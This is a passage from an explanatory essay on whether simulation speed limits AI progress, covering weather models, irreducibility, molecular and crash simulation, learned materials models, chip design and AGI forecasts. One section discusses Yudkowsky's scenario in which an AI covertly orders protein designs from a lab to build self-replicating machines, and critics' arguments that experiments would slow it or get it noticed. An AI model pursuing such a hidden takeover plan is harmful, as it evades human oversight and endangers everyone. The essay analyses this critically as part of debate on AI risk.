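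Later studies trace much of this result to how the researchers scored the forecasts. Suppose there is an 80% chance that tomorrow will reach 36°C and a 20% chance of a record 42°C. A model trained to minimise its average squared error will predict 37.2°C, so it will never predict the record. A physics-based model that produces one possible future will sometimes predict 42°C, and will sometimes be wrong. If researchers look only at days when a record fell, they count the first model's misses but not the second model's false alarms. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) finds that the ranking depends strongly on how the score weighs misses against false alarms, and that the models' forecasts contain similar amounts of information. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026), however, rates two learned models,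 GraphCast and FuXi, as the most informative in most settings after adjusting for such differences.

A learned ensemble avoids the problem by predicting the whole range of outcomes. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) tested such ensembles on extreme heat over land. They beat ECMWF's physics-based ensemble in every region and at every forecast range tested, including on record-breaking heat. *Beyond the record* (2026) reports the same for most of the weather variables it examined. These results weaken the claim that only explicit physics can deal with unprecedented events, though a record temperature usually exceeds the old one only slightly. Rasp and colleagues left extreme rainfall out of their evaluation because it is too rare to score reliably.

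### What learned weather models still take from physics

Most learned models depend heavily on the physics-based ones. Weather stations and satellites leave gaps, so forecasters estimate the full state of the atmosphere by combining the observations with a short physics-based forecast. They call the result an *analysis*. AIFS was trained on decades of analyses and starts each forecast from a new one. WeatherNext 3 also uses raw satellite images and learns from station measurements, but it still starts from an analysis. A model that learns only from analyses will inherit any bias in them, much as SuperMimic's world model inherited the mistakes of its physics engine.

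Learned models can also break physical laws. An earlier version of AIFS often predicted negative rainfall. Moldovan and colleagues prevented this by limiting the model's outputs to physically possible values. The Met Office's *New research shows AI can produce trustworthy, physically realistic weather forecasts* reports that models trained only to reduce average error tend to blur cold fronts and storm centres.

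The dependence on analyses may not last. ECMWF's *From observations to forecasts* (2026) describes a prototype that learns from observations alone and starts each forecast from the latest 30 hours of them. It can produce a forecast within minutes of new observations arriving, but it uses data from only some of the available instruments.

### Irreducible processes and coarse questions

The physicist Stephen Wolfram has suggested that many natural processes are *computationally irreducible*, meaning that there is no faster way to find their state after a million steps than to compute every step. The falling glass described earlier is reducible because a formula can replace the steps.

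Wolfram developed the idea with *cellular automata*. In the simplest kind, each cell in a row is either 0 or 1, and a fixed rule sets its next value from the current values of the cell and its two neighbours. There are 256 such rules. Wolfram conjectured from experiments that most of the rules with complicated behaviour are irreducible. Israeli and Goldenfeld's *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems* reports that rule 110, which can carry out any computation that an ordinary computer can, is the only one of the 256 proven irreducible.

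Israeli and Goldenfeld asked whether an irreducible process can be predicted in less detail. They grouped neighbouring cells into blocks, gave each block a single value and looked for a simpler rule that would predict the blocks exactly. Under rule 146, the individual cells look almost random. When the researchers grouped them in threes and gave a block the value 1 only if all three cells were 1, the blocks followed rule 128, under which a block stays 1 only if both its neighbours are also 1.

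Rule 128 has an obvious shortcut. A run of 1s loses one block at each end per step, so a run of 101 blocks shrinks to a single block after 50 steps and vanishes on the next. Each step for the blocks covers three steps for the cells, so calculating only how long the run lasts avoids simulating about 150 steps of apparently random behaviour.

Israeli and Goldenfeld found a coarser description of this kind for 240 of the 256 rules. They don't know whether the other 16 have none or whether the search needed more computing power. Not all of the descriptions they found help with prediction, because some are just as complicated as the original rules and others capture very little of their behavior. For rule 110, the simple description they found amounts to saying that the pattern 01010 never appears after the start. This proves that an irreducible process can have a predictable aspect, but that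 aspect may not be the one people care about.

Many physical systems can be predicted well enough without tracking every detail. *Prediction* (2010) gives the example of the air in an office, where each molecule's path becomes unpredictable after a few collisions, but a heating engineer needs only the temperature, which changes slowly and smoothly. The essay *Computable Systems and Learning* concludes that when predicting a system seems to require molecular detail, a robot should probably learn the system's overall behaviour or practise on the real thing rather than simulate every molecule.

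Irreducibility also prevents a simulation from skipping steps, but it doesn't limit how fast a computer runs them. A chip can apply rule 110 millions of times a second, so it could stay ahead of a physical process that followed the same rule once a second. Forecasters have no formula that gives next Tuesday's weather directly, yet their simulations run thousands of times faster than the weather.

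### Wolpert's theorem

In *On the computational capabilities of physical systems part I*, David Wolpert, then at NASA, proved that no computer, even an infinitely fast one, can be guaranteed to predict every physical system's behavior correctly before it occurs. His proof doesn't rely on chaos or quantum physics, and it holds even if somebody gives the computer the right answer in advance.

Wolpert's proof resembles the liar paradox. Suppose two computers, A and B, must each answer yes or no. Someone asks A, "Will B answer yes?" and asks B, "Will A answer no?" A is right only if the two answers are the same, and B is right only if they differ, so at least one computer must be wrong, whatever its program and however long it has. The proof covers any computer that could coexist with another equally powerful one somewhere in the universe. It also rules out a device that can infallibly measure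 anything or bring about any result.

*Physical limits of inference* (Wolpert, 2007) concludes that Pierre-Simon Laplace was wrong, in a limited sense, to think that complete knowledge of the present would allow flawless prediction of the future. A single failure in a computer's lifetime would satisfy the paper's theorem, and a computer can still be guaranteed to answer a particular question correctly. For example, *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017) describes a device that is certain to predict the state of the sky at noon correctly.

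A robot could therefore predict every omelette perfectly without contradicting Wolpert. The kind of problem he describes is more likely to arise with people or other machines that react to the robot's predictions. If a robot announces that a person will step left, the person can step right. A faster simulator would not prevent this, but the robot could keep the prediction to itself or wait for the person to move.

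### No fast-forwarding for quantum systems

Computer scientists have proved something closer to Wolfram's claim for quantum systems. A *Hamiltonian* describes a quantum system's energy and determines how the system's state changes over time. It is *sparse* if each basic state connects directly to only a few others. In 2007 Dominic Berry and colleagues proved that no general method can simulate every sparse Hamiltonian with a number of operations that grows more slowly than the simulated time. *Limitations on the simulation of non-sparse Hamiltonians* (Childs and Kothari, 2009) extended the result to systems with many connections.

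*On the Impossibility of General Parallel Fast-forwarding of Hamiltonian Simulation* (Chia, Chung and colleagues, 2023) outlines Berry's argument, which uses a system he and his colleagues designed. After a time proportional to n, the system's state reveals whether a string of n bits contains an odd number of 1s. Even a quantum computer has to look up bits in the string a number of times proportional to n to find this out. A simulation that took a shortcut would get the answer with fewer lookups than are required, so no such shortcut exists.

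Berry's proof left open whether many processors working in parallel could finish sooner. Chia and colleagues show that in general they can't, using systems that repeatedly scramble a piece of data, where each round needs the output of the last. For quantum computers that get a full description of the system, the proof relies on the assumption, widely made in cryptography but unproven, that such chains have no shortcut.

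These theorems concern the hardest systems in each class. *Fast-forwarding quantum evolution* (2021) notes that particular systems within a class can still have shortcuts, and Chia and colleagues list several types that a quantum computer can simulate exponentially faster than the general rule would suggest. It is very unlikely that every sparse system has such a large shortcut. *Fast-forwarding of Hamiltonians and Exponentially Precise Measurements* (2016) proves that this would let quantum computers quickly solve a huge class of problems, which computer scientists believe is impossible.

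According to the theorems, simulating a system for twice as long takes about twice the work, but they don't rule out simulations that run faster than real time. An ordinary physics engine that runs at a thousand times real time scales the same way. An engineer designing a battery has more reason to worry about the amount of computation quantum chemistry requires, which rises steeply with the number of electrons even when no time passes in the simulation. A robot cooking an egg can ignore the egg's quantum state.

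### Looking again

Processes with no shortcut make simulation a limit on intelligence only if a machine needs the details that have no shortcut and must know them before it acts. ActorNightly assumed both about human brains. But a robot sharing a kitchen with someone needs to know whether that person is about to reach for the hot pan, and it can do without knowing which neurons will fire. Nobody can measure the starting state of every neuron, so if brains are chaotic, even a simulator of unlimited speed would soon go wrong. People have the same limits and still predict each other well enough to cook together.

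People cope with such processes partly by watching what happens and adjusting. Suppose a robot balances a broom upright on its palm, with most of the broom's weight a metre above the hand. Any lean grows exponentially at a rate λ = √(g/h), where g is gravitational acceleration and h is the height of the weight. Here the rate is about 3.1 per second. If the robot holds its palm still, an undetected lean of a tenth of a degree becomes ten degrees in about a second and a half. Measuring the lean a thousand times more precisely would add only 2.2 seconds to that time.

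Yet a robot can keep the broom upright all day. If it checks the broom 50 times a second, an error grows by only about 6% between checks, and the robot can move its palm to cancel the lean. It never has to predict more than a fraction of a second ahead. Weather forecasters also benefit from using new observations more often. In a test by Rasp and colleagues, starting a new rain forecast every hour instead of every six hours added two to three hours of lead time, without any change to the model.

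Feedback helps only while there is still time to change the action. A robot can't correct its grip on a glass it has already dropped, and a city can't evacuate after the hurricane arrives. When feedback isn't possible, a coarse prediction is sometimes enough. A bridge designer needs to know how strong the worst storm in a century is likely to be, but not its date. The city needs to know roughly where this storm will land, several days ahead. Five-day forecasts of a hurricane's position are off by an average of 165 nautical miles (about 306 km), so officials may have to warn hundreds of kilometres of coast to protect the part the storm hits. Better observations and a more accurate model would reduce the length of coast they have to warn, but computing the same forecast faster would not.

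## Simulation in place of experiments

Car engineers need to know how a new door will crumple before the company pays for the tools to make it, a purchase that may be months away. Unlike hurricane forecasters, they don't have to predict a particular event before it happens, because the company chooses when to hold a crash test. Their simulator's speed should therefore be compared with that of a laboratory test, which takes far longer than the crash itself.

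### Slower than the event, quicker than the test

If H is the length of the event and s is the simulator's single-world speed, one simulated trial takes H/s. A real trial takes H plus the time P that people need to prepare it and analyse the results. The simulation finishes first if

s > H / (P + H)

When preparation takes much longer than the event, a simulator can be far slower than real time and still win.

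A head-on crash is over in about 0.12 seconds. Engineers simulate it with the finite element method, which divides the car into millions of small pieces and calculates their motion in short time steps. A step can't be longer than the time sound takes to cross the smallest piece, or the calculation becomes unstable. Sound travels through steel at about 5,000 metres per second, so if the smallest piece is five millimetres wide, each step covers a millionth of a second and the crash takes 120,000 steps. Engineers often leave such a model running overnight. If it runs for ten hours, the simulation takes 300,000 times as long as the crash. But if preparing another car for a laboratory test takes two weeks, that is about 34 times as long as the simulation.

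*Molecular dynamics* is slower still. It computes how every atom in a protein and the surrounding water moves. Chemical bonds vibrate so quickly that each step of the simulation usually covers only about two femtoseconds (two millionths of a billionth of a second). A graphics card that computes 3,000 steps a second, a realistic rate for a small protein, simulates six trillionths of a second of motion each second. D. E. Shaw Research builds computers for this work, and in 2021 its engineers advertised that one of them, Anton 3, could simulate 20 microseconds before lunch. The table assumes that a morning lasts four hours and uses the round figures above for the other machines.

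| Simulation | Length of event | Computing time | Real-time factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car crash, computer cluster | 0.12 seconds | 10 hours | 3 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Small protein, one graphics card | 1 microsecond | 46 hours | 6 × 10⁻¹² |
| Small protein, one graphics card | 1 millisecond | 5.3 years | 6 × 10⁻¹² |
| Small protein, Anton 3 | 1 millisecond | 8 days | 1.4 × 10⁻⁹ |

Many proteins take milliseconds to fold. If a laboratory needs a week to measure how one of them folds, the graphics card would take nearly 300 weeks to simulate the process, while Anton 3 would take about a week.

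The speed requirement is much stricter when the event is long. If a drug trial takes a year to prepare and then follows patients for five years, a simulated trial has to run at more than five-sixths of real time to finish first, though nobody can simulate a patient in anything like the necessary detail. The claim that a useful simulation must keep up with events is therefore nearly right for slow processes such as ageing, but a crash simulation can run many orders of magnitude slower than the crash and still be useful.

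### What a slow simulation can show

Even when an experiment is quicker, a simulation can be worth running because it can show details that instruments can't measure. In *How Fast-Folding Proteins Fold* (2011), Kresten Lindorff-Larsen and colleagues used an earlier Anton machine to simulate twelve small proteins, which folded and unfolded repeatedly. In most cases folding followed one main route, and the parts of the final structure appeared in a fairly regular order. The real proteins fold billions of times faster than the machine could simulate them, but no instrument can follow all their atoms as they fold. Similarly, crash engineers can read the stress at any point inside a simulated door, while a real door has room for only a few sensors.

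A simulator also lets engineers repeat a trial with only one thing changed. Suppose a thicker beam reduces the force on the driver's chest by 2%, but the force varies by 5% between real crashes of the same design, because no two cars or impacts are identical. To have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement by the usual statistical standard, the company would need to crash about 100 cars of each design. In a simulator, the car, the speed and the angle can be exactly the same both times, so two runs may be enough. (Engineers often need a few more, because a tiny change can make a metal panel buckle in a different direction.)

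Simulation can also save a lot of money. Ten hours on 500 processor cores costs $250 if each core costs five cents an hour, while a hand-built prototype can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. A simulated crash injures nobody, so engineers can put a detailed model of a human body in the seat and estimate how many ribs would break.

An engineer can simulate a car crash twice, changing only the thickness of a beam, but both runs share every mistake in the model. They show what the thicker beam would do if the simulated steel, welds and passengers behaved like real ones. A real crash can reveal a brittle weld that nobody thought to model, so manufacturers still crash real cars after thousands of simulated crashes.

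### The band-gap example

For some properties of materials, even a slow simulation isn't accurate enough. In *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots*, titotal (2023) describes himself as a computational physicist who works on nanoscale simulations. In an earlier essay, he used an example from that field to argue that limited computing power would constrain even a superintelligence.

One example is computing the *band gap* of a material, a range of energies that its electrons can't have. The band gap determines the colour of an LED and which light a solar cell absorbs. In principle, one can compute it from the Schrödinger equation, which physicists have known for a century, but this is difficult because every electron affects every other one. If a program divides space into ten points in each direction, describing N electrons exactly takes about 10³ᴺ numbers. For a salt crystal with 28 electrons,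 that is 10⁸⁴, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

Physicists therefore use approximations. A common one, the *local density approximation* (LDA), treats each electron as if the others were spread evenly around it. Its computation grows roughly with the cube of the number of electrons. Another method, GW, represents the interactions between electrons more faithfully, but its computation grows with the fourth power. titotal supposes that a 128-core computer takes one minute to run LDA for 100 electrons, and that the two methods differ only in how they scale.

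| Electrons | LDA (grows as N³) | GW (grows as N⁴) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 minute | 1 hour 40 minutes |
| 1,000 | 16 hours 40 minutes | 1.9 years |
| 10,000 | 1.9 years | 19,000 years |

Faster hardware only modestly increases the number of electrons a GW calculation can handle. A computer a thousand times as fast could finish the calculation for 1,000 electrons in under 17 hours instead of 1.9 years, but in 1.9 years it could handle only about 5,600 electrons.

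A completed GW calculation isn't guaranteed to be accurate either. LDA often gets the band gap wrong by a factor of two or more. In a comparison that titotal cites from a 2006 physics paper, the most complete version of GW was still off by 7% for calcium oxide, 8% for diamond and 11% for zinc oxide. With an 8% error, a material that emits green light at 530 nanometres could be predicted to emit anything from blue-green (490) to yellow (576). He concludes that no current method can guarantee accuracy to within 1% for an arbitrary material in a practical amount of time.

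Even a perfect method would describe only an ideal crystal. To predict the band gap of an actual lump of silicon, someone would have to measure its impurities and temperature and check whether it is a crystal at all.

titotal doesn't think this makes simulation useless. Rough calculations can sort through candidate materials before anyone makes them. Suppose there are 10,000 candidates and each takes a week to make and test, so that testing them one at a time would take 192 years. If three rounds of increasingly careful simulation each discard 90%, only ten weeks of laboratory work remain. The simulations can be wrong about many individual materials, as long as they don't discard all the good ones.

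titotal was arguing against a scenario from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for many years that advanced AI could kill everyone. In the scenario, an AI sends protein designs to a commercial laboratory, and somebody mixes the products to form a tiny factory that builds self-replicating machines. titotal split this plan into five steps and guessed, with more than 99% confidence, that at least one would be impossible to get right without substantial experimentation. Experiments would slow the AI down, and each would give it another chance to make a mistake or be noticed. The 99% is his personal estimate, and he says it applies only to that plan. A program that develops solar cells openly, with a laboratory's help, doesn't have to get anything right the first time.

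### Whether approximations get around the difficulty

Gwern Branwen, an independent essayist, answers a broader version of the argument in *Complexity no Bar to AI*. The technologist Ramez Naam had pointed out that simulating molecules is still hard, even though a dollar buys trillions of times as much computing as it did in the 1950s. He suggested that designing a more intelligent machine might be hard for the same reason, in which case each improvement would be harder than the last and progress would level off.

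Gwern replies that proofs about a problem's difficulty usually concern exact answers to the worst cases, which people seldom need. For example, finding the shortest route through a set of cities by checking every route quickly becomes impractical as the number of cities grows. Yet by 2007 researchers had found a tour of 1,904,711 cities that was within 0.0474% of the shortest possible length. People can also change the problem, for example by putting markings on a warehouse floor for robots that navigate poorly. And two agents that face the same steep growth in difficulty may still differ greatly in what they can do if one has better programs or a million times as much hardware.

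These points refute the claim that a hard problem must stop every machine at roughly the human level, but they answer titotal's example less well. The researchers who found the tour of the cities could prove how close it was to the best answer without visiting any of them. A physicist who calculates an approximate band gap usually has no such guarantee, and finds out how wrong it is by measuring the material.

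People who debated the nanotechnology scenario online disagreed about how much this matters. One argued that a designer can do what bridge builders do, which is to leave a margin for error and choose parts whose behaviour is easy to predict. For example, if the energy needed to break a chemical bond varies by 5% in ways that are hard to compute, the machine can apply 10% more than the calculation calls for.

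In a separate discussion, an entrepreneur who runs a molecular nanotechnology company described errors that a 10% margin wouldn't cover. Calculations that need little computing power had predicted precise sequences of reactions that then didn't work as expected in the laboratory. On silicon and gold, the surface atoms rearrange themselves in ways that these methods don't predict, so the surface can have a different shape from the one in the design.

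He and another participant tried to settle the matter by asking whether 10,000 of the best engineers, thinking for a billion years with limited computing power and no useful experiments, could design such machines correctly on the first attempt. The other participant gave them about a 40% chance. The entrepreneur gave them no chance, and compared the task to guessing how many fingers he was holding behind his back. That comparison goes too far, because the engineers would have chemistry papers with much evidence about how atoms behave, while someone guessing about his fingers would have no evidence. But he was right that engineers can learn by thinking only what their evidence already implies, and neither participant could show how much the evidence implies about machines that nobody has built.

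### Trial and error

Nikita Sokolsky (2022), in *Contra EY*, reaches a similar conclusion from the history of technology. The Wright brothers took four years to build a working aeroplane, and mass production took another 23. mRNA vaccines took 36 years to go from first synthesis to mass production. Sokolsky argues that even a brilliant AI would at first depend on people for its experiments and supplies, so he expects it to need at least 30 years before it could do without them. He rejects the idea that it could skip the experiments by simulating the world, because the simulation would have to be both perfect and efficient.

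Gwern's and titotal's examples show that a simulation can be useful without being perfect. The historical dates are also weak evidence about how much delay experiments caused, because they don't separate the time inventors spent waiting for results from the time they lacked money, materials or interest. One reader objected that for much of the 63 years in Sokolsky's history of the submarine, hardly anyone was trying to build one.

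After disappointing flights with their glider in 1901, the Wright brothers built a small wind tunnel and tested up to 200 model wings in it within a few months. Building and flying 200 gliders would have taken them decades. Like a computer simulation, the tunnel replaced slow trials with quick ones that still gave them the information they needed.

A more recent case on Sokolsky's list supports him better. Moderna produced the first batch of its Covid vaccine 45 days after scientists sequenced the virus. The clinical trials then took most of the rest of 2020. Designing the vaccine instantly would have brought it forward by a few weeks at most, and regulators could not have learned from a simulation how well the vaccine protected people.

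Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his co-author on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), address the objection on a page that accompanies the book, *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?* They grant that a civilisation thinking a thousand times faster than ours would not invent things a thousand times faster, because it would have to wait for results. But they argue that better thinkers need fewer experiments and can design faster ones. Among the methods they list are these:

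- look again at existing data, which may already contain the answer;
- run many quick, unreliable tests in parallel instead of one slow, reliable test;
- test many things at once and untangle the results afterwards;
- build a device that works whichever of the leading theories is true.

If a quick test gives the right answer 70% of the time, the majority result of 21 independent tests is right about 97% of the time. This requires the tests to fail for different reasons. Rerunning a flawed simulator gives the same wrong answer each time, so the method works better with varied laboratory tests than with repeated simulation.

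Their main example of using existing data is Einstein's general theory of relativity. Astronomers didn't test it on new observations until 1919, when they photographed stars near the sun during an eclipse. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that careful thinkers didn't need to wait, since the theory already explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory couldn't. This is a good example of a result that came from thought, but it is a favourable one, because planets move in nearly empty space and one short set of equations covers them all. A living cell, by contrast, has thousands of kinds of interacting parts, and biologists don't yet know what all of them do.

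They also cite the Human Genome Project, which finished two years early and $300 million under budget. Researchers mapped most of the genome in the last two years, after improving their methods and equipment. This supports the claim that clever people can speed up experiments, but they did it with better laboratory machines, and the DNA still had to go through those machines.

### Learned models of molecules and materials

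Protein structure prediction is the standard example of a shortcut around both simulation and experiment. At the rate in the table above, simulating a millisecond of a protein's motion takes a graphics card more than five years. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicts the final shape of many proteins in minutes without simulating how they fold. It learned from structures that biologists had already measured, and a public database now holds more than 200,000 of these. AlphaFold therefore saves experiments on new proteins by reusing the results of decades of earlier experiments. The nanotechnology entrepreneur made this point against hopes of a similar leap in his field, where no such collection exists.

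Sokolsky listed several things that AlphaFold couldn't do in 2022, such as showing a protein together with the metals and small molecules that bind to it. AlphaFold 3 has been able to predict many such combinations since 2024. His other complaint, that AlphaFold gives one shape for a protein that constantly moves, is also partly out of date. *Scalable emulation of protein equilibrium ensembles with generative deep learning* (Lewis et al., 2025) describes BioEmu, a model that samples a protein's possible shapes in proportion to how often they occur. It can generate thousands of them in about an hour on one graphics card.

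Slow simulation is still valuable as training data for faster models such as BioEmu. BioEmu's training data included more than 200 milliseconds of molecular dynamics, together with measured structures and stabilities. A single card would need about 1,000 years to produce that much simulation at the rate in the table. The trained model can make predictions for new proteins without more slow simulation. It predicts how common each shape is, but not how the protein gets from one to another. Its estimates of the energy difference between shapes are accurate to about one kilocalorie per mole, so the predicted ratio of two shapes at room temperature may be wrong by a factor of about five.

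In 2023, titotal wrote that machine learning mostly made calculations faster without making them more accurate, because the models learned from the same approximate methods. Giulia Luise and colleagues (2025), in *Accurate and scalable exchange-correlation with deep learning*, instead trained a model called Skala on slower, more accurate calculations. Skala replaces the approximate term for how electrons interact. For the energy needed to pull small molecules apart into atoms, it comes close to the accuracy of careful experiments and takes roughly as much computation as the ordinary approximate methods. This weakens the idea that speed and accuracy are related by a fixed exponent. But small molecules are a favourable case, because accurate calculations are feasible for them and can serve as training data. The result doesn't extend to the band gaps of crystals.

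Laboratory tests give a better idea of what these models can replace. In *A generative model for inorganic materials design* (2025), Claudio Zeni and colleagues at Microsoft present MatterGen, which proposes crystals with requested properties. They requested a bulk modulus (a measure of stiffness) of 200 gigapascals, and collaborators made one of the proposed materials, a compound of tantalum, chromium and oxygen. Its bulk modulus was 169 gigapascals, about 15% below the target, and its tantalum and chromium atoms were partly mixed up, unlike those in the proposed crystal. The chemist Mikkel Juelsholt later argued that the compound had been known since 1972 and was in the training data. If so, the experiment shows that MatterGen can find a material close to a specification, but not that it invented one. A single sample is also too little evidence to judge how often its proposals work.

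Chai Discovery's *Zero-shot antibody design in a 24-well plate* (2025) reports a larger test, in which the company's model, Chai-2, designed up to 20 antibodies or similar proteins for each of 52 targets. About 16% of the designs bound to their targets, and half the targets had at least one design that bound. The company says that earlier computational methods succeeded less than a hundredth as often, and that the whole process took under two weeks.

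If each design had an independent 16% chance of success, 20 attempts would yield at least one success for about 97% of targets. The actual share was 50%, so the successes were concentrated on certain targets, and the model produced none for the others. More designs of the same kind might not help with those. The laboratory also tested only early steps towards a drug. The company still needs lengthy tests in animals and patients to find out whether an antibody that binds to its target is safe and effective in people.

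These models mainly reduce the number of candidates a laboratory has to test. If one candidate in six works rather than one in a thousand, a team can order a few dozen samples instead of thousands. The team still has to test those samples because the model can't identify which of its proposals will work.

### An argument about chips in 2012

Chip design is a cleaner test of whether simulation could limit AI, because engineers simulate each new chip extensively on existing chips before a factory makes it. If AI systems designed their own hardware, faster simulation would give them better chips, which would speed up simulation further.

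*Sustained Strong Recursion*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, proposed a thought experiment about this loop. How much would the development of Intel's next generation of chips slow down if its engineers had only computers from 1998, or speed up if they had computers from 2018 but couldn't learn from their design? The essay's author had never worked at Intel and couldn't give the answer.

In 2012 two other users of the forum argued about it directly. One held that every new chip needs long simulations on the previous generation's machines, however intelligent its designers are, and that this helps explain the steady pace of Moore's law (the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip). More advanced chips take more computation to simulate, so a computer from 1980 would need months or years to simulate a processor from 2012.

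The other user argued that simulation didn't limit how fast Intel designed chips. If the simulation had to run in sequence on one fast processor, chip design should have slowed down in the 2000s, when processors stopped getting much faster at sequential work, but it didn't. If the simulation could run on many processors at once, Intel could have bought more of them.

The first user replied that companies buy enough computing to stay on schedule and no more. If an engineer spends 30% of the working day waiting for simulations, that share limits how much it is worth spending to shorten the wait. He added that Nvidia pays for expensive specialized machines to emulate its new designs before manufacture, so waiting must cost it something.

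Both of them could be right, because they had different designers in mind, and simulation speed limits a designer more the faster the designer thinks. With the 30% figure, an infinitely fast simulator would make a human engineer only about 1.4 times as productive. An AI that did the remaining 70% of the work instantly would be 3.3 times as fast as the engineer, and would spend all its time waiting for simulations. The sceptical user accepted this, and reckoned that if a year's progress contained one month of unavoidable computing, removing the human work would make progress twelve times as fast, and the simulations would then probably be the bottleneck.

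An AI limited by simulation speed would have good reason to shorten its simulations. Around 2022, Nvidia announced a learned tool that cut a circuit calculation from three hours to three seconds, with 94% accuracy. Engineers can use such a tool to compare many designs and save the slow calculation for the final check, when a mistake would be expensive.

But manufacturing would soon become the slowest step. Sokolsky quotes a comment that puts the time from raw materials to finished chips at about 14 to 24 weeks. Even at 14 weeks, plus a month of simulation, a cycle that now takes a year would still take more than 18 weeks, making it less than three times as fast. Perfect simulation would remove that month and prevent failed designs from having to go back to the factory, but it wouldn't shorten the manufacturing itself.

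### The pace of the outside world

Some writers think the outside world will limit AI no matter how good simulators become. They disagree about which part of an experiment causes the delay and how much a clever designer can shorten it.

Kevin Kelly argues that the pace of physical processes limits progress, because people have to test their models at the pace of the thing modelled. He uses "thinkism" to mean the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems such as curing cancer and prolonging life. He argues that no amount of thought will reveal how cells age. His argument concerns H, the length of the event in the inequality at the start of this section. It is strongest for ageing, since it takes a long time to test whether a treatment adds 20 years to people's lives.

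The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor put more weight on what society will permit. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that much valuable knowledge can come only from trying things on people and institutions, as in drug trials or economic policy. Because such experiments can cause social harm, they expect societies to stop AI developers from scaling them up quickly, and they think societies would be right to do so. A faster simulator would change little, because even if it correctly predicted that a new drug or a driverless car was safe, the public would have reason to demand evidence from outside the simulator.

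Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, accepts much of this in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He lists the speed of the outside world and the need for data among the limits on what intelligence can achieve, and notes that cells and animals can't be hurried. Yet he expects AI to compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten, because he thinks intelligence can gradually find ways around these limits, for example by designing tests on cells that answer questions which used to require live animals. Yudkowsky and Soares take a similar position but give no such figure.

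The disagreement is clearest over clinical trials. Amodei suggests that trials are slow partly because most drugs work only a little. The statistics partly support him. The number of patients a trial needs falls with the square of the drug's effect, so a drug that works four times as well needs about a sixteenth as many patients, and a company can recruit them much sooner. But side effects that take five years to develop will still take five years to appear in a smaller trial. Kelly would expect to wait the five years, and Narayanan and Kapoor would want regulators to insist on it. Amodei's forecast depends on finding an early sign, such as a change in the blood, that reliably predicts the later harm. Researchers can learn which signs are reliable only by following some patients for the full five years, unless earlier trials have already recorded the answer.

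## What the claim is worth in AI forecasts

Whether a shortage of good simulators delays "advanced AI" depends on what a forecaster means by the term. The shortage might hold up robot cooks for years without holding up an AI that writes software, just as a five-year trial delays a drug but not the arrival of a machine that could design the drug.

### Definitions with and without physical skill

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey of AI experts and "superforecasters", people with unusually good records of predicting events. It defines AGI as a system on the market that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. Running the system must cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour. A machine could meet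 this definition without being able to handle physical objects. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, uses a looser definition that also leaves out physical skill. It compares researchers' forecasts of when AI could do most purely cognitive work better, faster and more cheaply than people.

The forecasting website Metaculus asks when the "first general AI system" will appear. To qualify, a system must meet four conditions. One is general robotic ability, which requires it to assemble a complicated model car from instructions when given suitable hardware. A separate Metaculus question about "weakly general" AI has no robotics condition. The table shows the forecasts on both questions in late October 2026, alongside those from the institute's survey in April and May.

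| Forecast | Needs physical skill | Median date | Middle half of the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, weakly general AI | No | September 2027 | September 2026 to November 2029 |
| Metaculus, first general AI system | Yes | November 2030 | March 2028 to October 2036 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | No | 2050 | 2039 to 2065 |

The institute's superforecasters gave a median of 2047. These survey dates assume that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, which the median expert considers 80% likely. Multiplying that 80% by the 50% chance implied by a median date gives a chance of roughly 40% by 2050.

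If physical skill were the main thing delaying advanced AI, forecasts for systems that require it should have the latest dates. Metaculus users do expect the system with robotic ability about three years after the one without, although it also has to pass harder tests of conversation and knowledge. But the institute's experts expect a system with no robotic ability about 20 years later than Metaculus users expect one that has it. The two groups are different people, and the experts' question included a demanding standard for every desk job, a limit on cost and a vote by the panel. The gap between their forecasts therefore doesn't measure how long robotics will take.

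The forecast for the system with robotic ability is also unstable. In December 2024 its median was 2031. By July 2026 the median was October 2032, and three months later it was November 2030.

### Fast progress without physics

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of a software task by how long it takes a skilled person, and estimates the longest task a model can complete at a given success rate. When the institute's survey opened on 20 April 2026, the longest task at 80% success was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which reached 3 hours 6 minutes. That date only marks when METR published the result, so the models did not improve that much in 18 days. But most of the progress that experts expected for the year had arrived with more than seven months to go.

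AI has also made progress in mathematics and in forecasting itself. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) describes a forecaster who had written a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best people. The forecaster had doubted that the models could produce insights near the frontier of human knowledge, but changed their mind once models solved important open problems in mathematics. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI agents were statistically indistinguishable from skilled human forecasters on its own benchmark. Telling the Future's writer works with a company that sells AI forecasts, but Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reaches a similar conclusion. It adds that general-purpose models such as ChatGPT and Claude are only about six months behind specialised forecasting systems.

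Forecasting is a useful test of the claim about simulation because the questions concern the real world. An AI agent answered one question by reading election results in Amharic from documents published by Ethiopia's election board, and for another it followed Vatican newsletters for the Pope's travel plans. The agents rely on documents, past frequencies and a lot of analysis. The agent in these examples did not compute the movements of voters or the Pope, or the firing of their neurons, which ActorNightly's argument would require.

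Forecasting results are weaker evidence about planning. A planner has to know what would happen if it took a given action. About a year before Astral Codex Ten's essay, AI forecasters did significantly worse on questions of the form "if this happens, how likely is that?" The experts consulted for the essay thought the systems were still worse at such questions than top superforecasters.

Software and mathematics suit machine learning because a computer can check much of the work. It can run a program against a set of tests in seconds or verify each step of a formal proof. Training doesn't depend on estimates of physical quantities such as friction, because the programs run in training are the same kind as those run in actual use. A test run doesn't compute how a physical situation unfolds, even if one calls it a simulation, and plenty of computers can do it.

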